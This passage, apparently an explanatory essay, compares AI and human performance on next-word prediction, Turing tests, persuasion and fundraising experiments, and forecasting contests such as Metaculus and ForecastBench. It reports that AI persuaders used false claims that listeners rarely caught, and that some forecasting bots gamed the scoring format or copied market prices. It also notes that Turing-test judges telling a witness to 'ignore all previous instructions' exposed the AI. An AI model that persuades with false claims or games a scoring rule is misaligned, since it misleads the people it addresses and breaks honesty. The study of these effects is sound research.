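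The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Every player also did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size.

One objection is that people aren't trained to predict the next word. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is very little compared with a model's training, which covers more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The players also had to guess tokens, which often split words in odd places. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

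Models also know more facts than people do, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this may explain their lead in predicting the next word. A person reading a match report from the Bulgarian football league has little chance of guessing the goalkeeper's surname, however well they understand the report. The paper also points out that a model can predict tokens well and still plan badly.

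Accuracy counts only the top guess, but a model gives a probability to every possible token. Researchers score these probabilities with a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/2 for one token and 1/8 for another, L is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

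Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and asked how likely each was. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because the test covered only 120 passages and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Perplexity also heavily penalises overconfidence, so people may have scored worse partly because they are bad at stating probabilities.

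GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but it wrote less coherently than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, whereas a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. To write like people, a model would therefore have to come close to the best possible prediction, not just predict better than they do.

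### How much text a judge needs

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an argument by the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu that connects prediction with output. Suppose a judge reads a text that is equally likely to come from a person or a machine, and knows how probable each token would be from either source. For each token, the judge divides the machine's probability by the person's, then multiplies the results. If the first four tokens give ratios of 2, 3, ½ and 7, the odds are 21 to 1 that a machine wrote the text.

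Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the judge can keep a running total of evidence. The unit is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. If a machine is writing, the judge gains on average D nats per token, where D is the divergence between the two sources:

D = average of ln(machine's probability ÷ person's probability)

After n tokens the judge has about n × D nats. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3 nats, so the judge needs roughly this many tokens:

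n = ln(20)/D

That is 60 tokens (about 50 words) if D is 0.05, and 600 tokens if D is 0.005. These are averages, and the odds will go up and down within any one text.

D depends on how well the model predicts human text. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because people are not fully predictable. If the human and the machine are already similar, D roughly equals the model's average error, in nats, minus this unavoidable error. Halving the avoidable error therefore doubles the amount of text the judge needs.

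Real judges don't know the exact probabilities, which makes them slower than a perfect judge. To estimate how much slower, Liu used a 2023 online game, "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens from each side. That is 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token, so they would have needed 100 to 300 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1. Liu estimates that a perfect judge would have gained 0.14 nats per token, which makes people 5 to 14 times slower. This comparison is very rough, because the game used several models and their developers had not published the necessary details.

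The argument also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate and that the judge only reads. A judge who can ask questions may find one that exposes the machine immediately. Modern chatbots also differ from the model in the argument because their developers train them further to be helpful. This can give them a recognisable style even if the underlying model predicts human text extremely well.

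Even if D were zero, the machine would write only as well as the people it imitated. A perfect imitation of average web text would include the usual mistakes. D is also an average over tokens, so it barely reflects the few that matter most. One wrong rent figure hardly affects the average over a 5,000-token lease, but it could make the lease useless. A machine's work can also be excellent and still be easy to recognise as a machine's.

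Liu applies the argument to scientific papers and estimates that scaling up GPT until its papers could pass as human-written would cost about 200 years of world GDP. But an AI-written paper had satisfied workshop reviewers by 2025, so satisfying a reviewer is evidently much easier than fooling a perfect judge.

### Turing tests with two witnesses

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a modern version of Turing's imitation game. A judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and had five minutes to work out which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human talking to the judge in four others. After exclusions, 1,023 games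 remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

Jones and Bergen gave some models only a short prompt to convince the judge that they were human. They told others to also play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, a persona they chose after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent.

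They later repeated the experiment with 205 new people from Prolific and a 15-minute limit. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often judges picked each AI system as the human.

| AI system | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
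| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Bergen told Dolan that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it. The people who found the right persona therefore deserve some of the credit for the result. Still, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast even without the persona. Turing predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, and overall they were right 64% of the time.

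GPT-4.5's score of 73% is higher than a human witness gets, but judges would have picked it only half the time if it were indistinguishable from a person. If the judges had reversed every verdict, they would have been right in 73% of games, so the conversations contained evidence of which witness was human, and the judges misread it. Liu's model can't explain this, because a judge who is merely slow should still be right more than half the time.

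The judges' methods help explain their mistakes. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

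The result for LLaMa is less clear. Students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. But the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so LLaMa may have been noticeably less convincing than a person.

It is also unclear how much the extra ten minutes helped. LLaMa scored 56% at both lengths, but the five-minute figure combines students with people from Prolific, who were easier to fool. Among the Prolific judges alone, its score fell from 65% to 56%. The drop could be due to chance, but it would be expected if judges gather evidence as they go. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used online discussions among several people, found no significant effect of length.

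Nobody appears to have repeated the three-party test with expert judges, which Dolan mentions as a subject for future research. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did not do consistently better. But this is weak evidence about how specialists would do if they knew which questions tend to expose a model.

AI systems do much worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation in English, listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8% of the time and real people to be human 86.7% of the time. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, 2026) tested 37 AI systems on six tasks, including describing pictures and estimating colours, and found that the gap between AI and people was narrowing.

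### Persuading people and raising money

Persuading people to spend or give money is a paid profession, while passing for human is worth little to an employer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments. The experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

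In the first three experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's views on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
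| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The comparison groups were unusually strong. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people, and the debaters included four world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy questions, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the main estimates, none of the 275 people from the public and debating groups was as persuasive as the AI.

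Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is much better evidence of parity than LLaMa's result in the Turing test, because the interval rules out a difference of more than two points either way.

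Whether the AI is more skilled than the debaters or only faster matters to a psychologist, but a campaign manager would benefit either way. The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because people could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A professional who works by text message can do both.

The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Ranking the persuaders by accuracy might therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by persuasiveness.

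The fourth experiment measured output in money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

Compared with people who had a conversation about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. That comes to about £67 extra from 1,019 conversations with canvassers and £325 extra from 1,528 with the AI. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The claim that it was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to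 11.6 pence. If the lead was 14.7 pence, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the bottom of that range and 2.3 times at the top.

These sums are far too small to show that the AI could run a profitable fundraising campaign. A typical conversation took ten minutes, so the canvassers earned about £23 in wages for each extra 6.6 pence they raised. The participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received. They were paid to take part in the conversation, whereas a real fundraiser first has to get a stranger to stop and listen.

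The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

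AppcoUK's real campaigns for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the AI could persuade people to give that much of their own money or whether it could compete with in-person canvassers.

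## Forecasting contests on Metaculus

The best-known contests between people and AI at predicting real events take place on Metaculus, a website where forecasters give probabilities for future events and get scores once the outcomes are known. One is FutureEval, a tournament for AI forecasting programs (bots) in which a panel of professional forecasters secretly answers some of the same questions. The other is the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, including bots. In 2026, the professionals finished slightly ahead of the bots in FutureEval, and a bot won the Cup.

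### How FutureEval works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Others asked for a number, such as Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter, or a choice from several options. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half, so developers had little chance to help their bots with individual questions.

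Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picks its professionals for their records on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of that period, so they had far less time but slightly more recent news.

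For the main comparison, Metaculus combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. On yes-or-no questions, the team forecast was the median of the members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99 questions in the comparison.

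### Head-to-head scores and peer scores

A head-to-head score compares two forecasters, or two teams, on one question:

score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a bot gives an event 80% and a professional gives it 90%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −11.8. If it doesn't happen, the bot gave that outcome 20% and the professional gave it 10%, so the bot scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or +69.3.

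A peer score is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else who answered the question. If a third forecaster had given the event 50% and it happened, the professional's peer score would be 35.3, the bot's 17.6 and the third forecaster's −52.9. The scores on a question always add up to zero. Comparing forecasters on the same question adjusts for its difficulty, which a Brier score doesn't do, but a peer score of 15 takes less skill to get against weak opponents than against strong ones.

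### Spring 2026: −1.25 points

These are the bot team's average head-to-head scores against the professionals in every tournament where Metaculus compared them. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
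| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bot team would score −1.25 if it gave 79% to every outcome to which the professionals gave 80%. It would score −20.03 if it gave those outcomes only 65%. The last two intervals are far apart, so the bots' improvement is well established, although the questions were different.

The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but their average lead was tiny because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A forecaster can win most questions without being the better forecaster. In the example above, if the event's true chance is 80%, the bot is exactly right and the professional is overconfident. The professional wins four times out of five, but the bot comes out 4.4 points ahead on average because its rare wins are much bigger. Metaculus doesn't say whether overconfidence explains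 the professionals' results, and other patterns of error could produce the same numbers.

Nine of the ten professionals also beat every bot, but the margins were small. The mean of the professionals' average peer scores on the 99 questions was 22.6, and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score, so a good forecaster usually scores lower by leaving a question unanswered. GreeneiBot2 left five unanswered, and if it had done as well on those as on the others, its total would have passed the ninth professional's.

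Combining forecasts also helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding bots stopped helping after about ten, and a team of all 173 did clearly worse. The professionals had probably already gained some of the benefit of combining forecasts, since they could read one another's before settling on their own.

The bots scored −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, their worst result, and −2.51 on yes-or-no questions. They beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions about numbers. Part of this lead may come from the controls, because a bot can submit an exact probability curve through software, while a person has to shape it by clicking on a screen. Some developers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better forecasting. Metaculus changes the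 format of a question when it discovers this.

### Why the result isn't a tie

The professionals' lead in spring 2026 is not statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would give the professionals a lead at least this large in about one tournament in four. The data don't show that the teams are equal either, because they are also compatible with a lead of nearly five points for the professionals or more than two for the bots.

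Treating such a result as a tie can be misleading, as the fourth quarter of 2024 shows. The professionals' lead of 8.9 points that quarter wasn't statistically significant either, and Metaculus said in the title of its report that bots were closing the gap. But the professionals won the next two tournaments by 17.7 and 20.03 points.

If Metaculus had set a limit of five points for parity beforehand, the spring result would have passed, since the whole interval is less than five points from zero. But five points is a large gap, because Metaculus (2026) estimates that plain models improve by about 0.9 points a month and would therefore take more than five months to gain that much. To pass with a limit of three points, the tournament would need about 420 shared questions instead of 99, if the average and spread of scores stayed the same.

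The bots in that tournament are also out of date. Most of the best ones used GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Metaculus does not appear to have published a comparison of bots and professionals for the summer tournament, which ended in September.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs three Cups a year, each lasting four months. It adds about four questions a week and awards $5,000 in prizes, which bots are not eligible to win. Unlike FutureEval, which scores the forecast in place when a question closes, the Cup averages scores over the time a question is open, so entrants gain by being right early and updating quickly when news arrives.

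The table shows the best AI results in the last four Cups. It also gives the place of the best plain model Metaculus entered, where Metaculus has reported it.

| Cup | Best AI places | Plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic 8th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37th of 551 |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic 4th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23rd of 539 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen 3rd | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33rd of 1,130 |
| Summer 2026 | laertes 1st, Mantic 2nd, FutureSearch 5th | – |

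Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch are startups that build AI forecasters. The fourth place comes from a news item, *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), and Preseen's third place from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The summer 2026 Cup was the first that a bot won. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) cites the official results, in which the bot laertes came first and Mantic second. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang developed laertes and that people took third and fourth place. The summer Cup is the latest with a final result, since the fall Cup normally runs until around the new year.

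Partway through the summer, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at only 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Luck matters a lot in the Cup because it has only about fifty questions. FutureEval had nearly 300, and the intervals around the top ten bots' average scores were still about 8.5 points wide, too wide to say which bot was best. With fifty questions, similar intervals would be more than twice as wide. Midway through the summer Cup, Preseen's bot, which had come third in spring, was 40th, and only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

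However, those two bots were laertes and Mantic, which went on to finish first and second. Mantic has now been in the top ten of four Cups in a row, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. Liang's bot was also good enough to make the ten-bot team in FutureEval in spring. The evidence that the best bots belong among the top entrants is therefore stronger than the evidence that laertes is the best forecaster in the world.

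Luck and skill are hard to separate, as one question from the summer Cup shows. Early in the contest, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the consensus was roughly 30%. He won, so Mantic scored about 29 points more than the consensus for as long as those forecasts stood. If he had lost, it would have scored about 15 points less. Even if the consensus probability was exactly right, Mantic had about a 30% chance of outscoring it on this question. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's chief executive, chose this example for CNA, and presumably could have chosen less favorable ones.

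The people in the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and few experts would spend four months on it for a share of $5,000. Unlike the FutureEval professionals, the participants don't work as a team. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict contests between people and machines, even though its author works with Preseen.

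Entrants can also see the community prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts, once Metaculus reveals it. This prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's general leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A bot could therefore do quite well in the Cup by copying it, but is unlikely to win that way.

Neither contest tests predictions several years ahead, which many institutions need. They also mostly leave out conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tested it about a year earlier. Experts told the blog that AI was probably still behind the best people at conditional questions.

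### What scaffolds add

All the top-placed bots in the Cup use scaffolds. To measure how much scaffolds help, Metaculus also enters plain models in its contests. Each of these bots searches for news, is given a prompt of about 30 lines, answers it five times and combines the five forecasts.

In the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the five best bots from outside developers beat a plain bot that used the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold adds as much as about nine months of model progress, at 0.9 points a month. This estimate may be too high, because picking the five best of 134 bots after the results are known favors lucky bots. Astral Codex Ten's more recent estimate is about six months.

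Scaffolds used to matter less. A plain bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025 and came second in the next. The best plain bot was 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. Part of that decline is probably because other developers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus kept its bots unchanged. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, whereas nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

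A typical scaffold does more research and makes more attempts. GreeneiBot2 runs several news searches at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines forecasts from repeated runs. In autumn 2025, prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. Many developers also cap their bots' probabilities. This lowers a bot's score slightly when it is right, but limits how many points it loses when it misreads a question and is almost certain of the wrong answer.

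Some scaffolds correct a bot's tendency to be overconfident or underconfident by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes. In one Metaculus analysis, this improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Developers can also test a bot on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. A model may also know the outcome if its training data include the event, so these tests can overstate a bot's skill.

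Nobody knows which of these features helps most. Metaculus checked 33 features in its spring survey of developers and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none with a statistically significant link to the score. Expensive engineering doesn't seem essential, since Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and it beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests most of the skill comes from language models that anyone can rent.

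### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will never "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten quotes their argument in full. They think most real-world tasks differ from chess, where human limitations let machines far surpass people. Events such as elections depend partly on chance, which leaves an error that no forecaster can remove, and they think trained people are already close to that minimum.

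How far AI could outscore people depends on how far people are from the best possible forecast. Suppose the best possible forecast is 30%. A perfect forecaster would beat a team of professionals by only 0.6 points on average if the team said 35%, and by 8.2 points if it said 50%.

The argument's weak point is that the best possible forecast depends on what the forecaster can find out. An event that looks like a toss-up to someone who has read the newspapers may be fairly predictable to someone who has also read ten thousand local documents. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do a week of its author's research in half an hour. There must still be a limit to how predictable events are. Weather forecasts become useless after about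 15 days because small atmospheric disturbances grow quickly, but nobody has found the equivalent limit for politics.

The results so far don't settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics also expect AI to match people before it overtakes them, so the −1.25 in FutureEval fits both views. So does the parity claimed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, where superforecasters are people with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters. The summer Cup is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because its human entrants weren't a trained team and its questions also covered oil prices and whether one Shakira song would overtake another in the charts.

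A single win over the professionals wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either, because bots exactly as good as the professionals would win about half of all tournaments. Forecasters on Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?* give such a win a 98% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, so a fair test would need to set a threshold in advance. With a threshold of five points, for example, their prediction would be wrong if a bot team beat a professional team on geopolitical questions two seasons in a row, with the whole uncertainty interval for its lead above five points each time.

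If the bot team keeps gaining 0.9 points a month, it should be nearly ten points ahead by spring 2027. A tournament with 99 questions would be enough to detect that lead, but one with only a few questions on geopolitics might not be. If the gap instead stayed near zero for two years while language models kept improving at other work, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

But the gap could also stay near zero because the professionals start copying the bots' forecasts. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. If every professional did the same, the human team would improve whenever the bots did. Metaculus would need a second panel of professionals, working without AI, to tell whether people had reached the limit or were only copying the bots.

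## ForecastBench and the dispute over superforecasters

In Metaculus's contests, people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2024, instead compares each new AI system's forecasts with those that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. The institute said in July 2026 that AI models had likely matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the comparison was unfair.

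### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400 metres individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from Metaculus and three other sites where people bet on events or forecast them. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

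Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away. Every night, a program checks the sources, scores the questions whose answers are now known and updates the leaderboard. Market questions and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed superforecasters and 500 members of the public. The superforecasters had nine days, and each started with 20 questions chosen at random from a set of 200. About eight of them answered each question, and the researchers used the median forecast. In the first results, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict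 the future?* that by October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd place, while the superforecasters were still first.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a number that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A higher index is better. Answering 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50%. The Brier score equals (1 − index)², so the superforecasters' overall index at the time, 70.6%, converts to 0.086, which matches their published Brier score.

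An index of 70.6% doesn't mean that the superforecasters got 70.6% of the questions right. A forecaster who gave a 51% chance to every event that happened and a 49% chance to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51%.

The choice of scale also affects how big the gap between AI and superforecasters looks. In April 2026, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converts these to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concludes that the AI's error was about 50% larger. That is correct for squared error, which Brier scores measure, but if we take the square root of each score, the AI's error was only 23% larger.

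Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts just as the Brier score does, but withdrew the claim after two readers found the mistake. If the index covered a single question, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would do best on average by saying 100%. With hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

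The superforecasters haven't taken part in ForecastBench since July 2024, so newer models have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question.

For market questions, the estimate of difficulty is the market's own squared error. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores from the institute's published data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. A model with a Brier score of 0.060 on questions where the market has 0.070 would get −0.010. It would rank below the superforecasters despite its better raw score, because its questions were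 easier.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. If the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the old one by 0.03 on the 2026 questions, the new model ranks 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. This only works if the old model is as good at the 2026 questions as it was at the 2024 ones, which is doubtful because its knowledge gets out of date. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends. As a result, a comparison with 2024 has to pass through more models, and each one adds some error.

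Published ForecastBench index values from different months are not comparable. To turn an adjusted market score into an index, ForecastBench adds back the market's average Brier score over all its questions. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as the pool of questions got harder, so the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though none of their forecasts changed.

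### The July 2026 claim

The Forecasting Research Institute based its claim on the tournament leaderboard, where entrants may use scaffolds, search and combinations of models. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

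If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure was 14% to 16%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system had passed them on market questions. The institute considers market questions in some ways a better test because they often require judgment about one-off events. On 11 August, Cassi's market index was 76.6 and the superforecasters' was 75.6.

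By Dominus's figures, this lead is uncertain. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on the Brier score (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354), so Cassi leads by about 0.005. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.029 in Cassi's. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 overall. The market results don't rule out a human lead of about that size today.

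The institute acknowledges much of this. It says that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may change as more answers come in, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Preliminary rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment points out that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but only one still did in April.

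### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects most strongly to the frozen human baseline. Developers can improve their systems and enter again every two weeks, while the superforecasters are still judged on the forecasts they made in July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the objection is reasonable. AI developers have also had two years to study the question templates, which were new to the superforecasters.

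The age of the superforecasters' market forecasts does not as clearly favour AI. Their forecasts are scored against market prices from 2024, while a model's are scored against prices from 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders now use AI, today's systems are held to a higher standard. But if superforecasters have improved by using AI themselves, the old baseline understates their ability. Only a new round can show which effect is larger.

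Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who warned that with enough attempts, one system would beat the baseline by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating it by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Seventeen entries beat the baseline, which is harder to attribute to luck, but three of them came from one company, Torchcast, and entries that answer the same questions can all get lucky together.

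Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions from about halfway through the nine days. But the superforecasters couldn't keep updating their forecasts for months, and Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people to a question, twice ForecastBench's average.

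The human forecast had an advantage because it was the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than the group's typical member. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the benchmark compared a crowd of people with a single model. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The company also doubts that market questions test judgment. Two of the institute's examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate statistics help a forecaster a lot with both questions. Good Judgment's clients ask about situations with much less data.

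Good Judgment argues that superforecasters still have an edge, citing a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. The US central bank normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions.

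Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin, but this was out of date by July. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead in the summer contest at an insignificant 0.26 points.

### Copying the market price

Tournament entrants receive each market question with a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can score well by repeating that price, and GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

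The table gives market scores for August 2026, as calculated by Dominus.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
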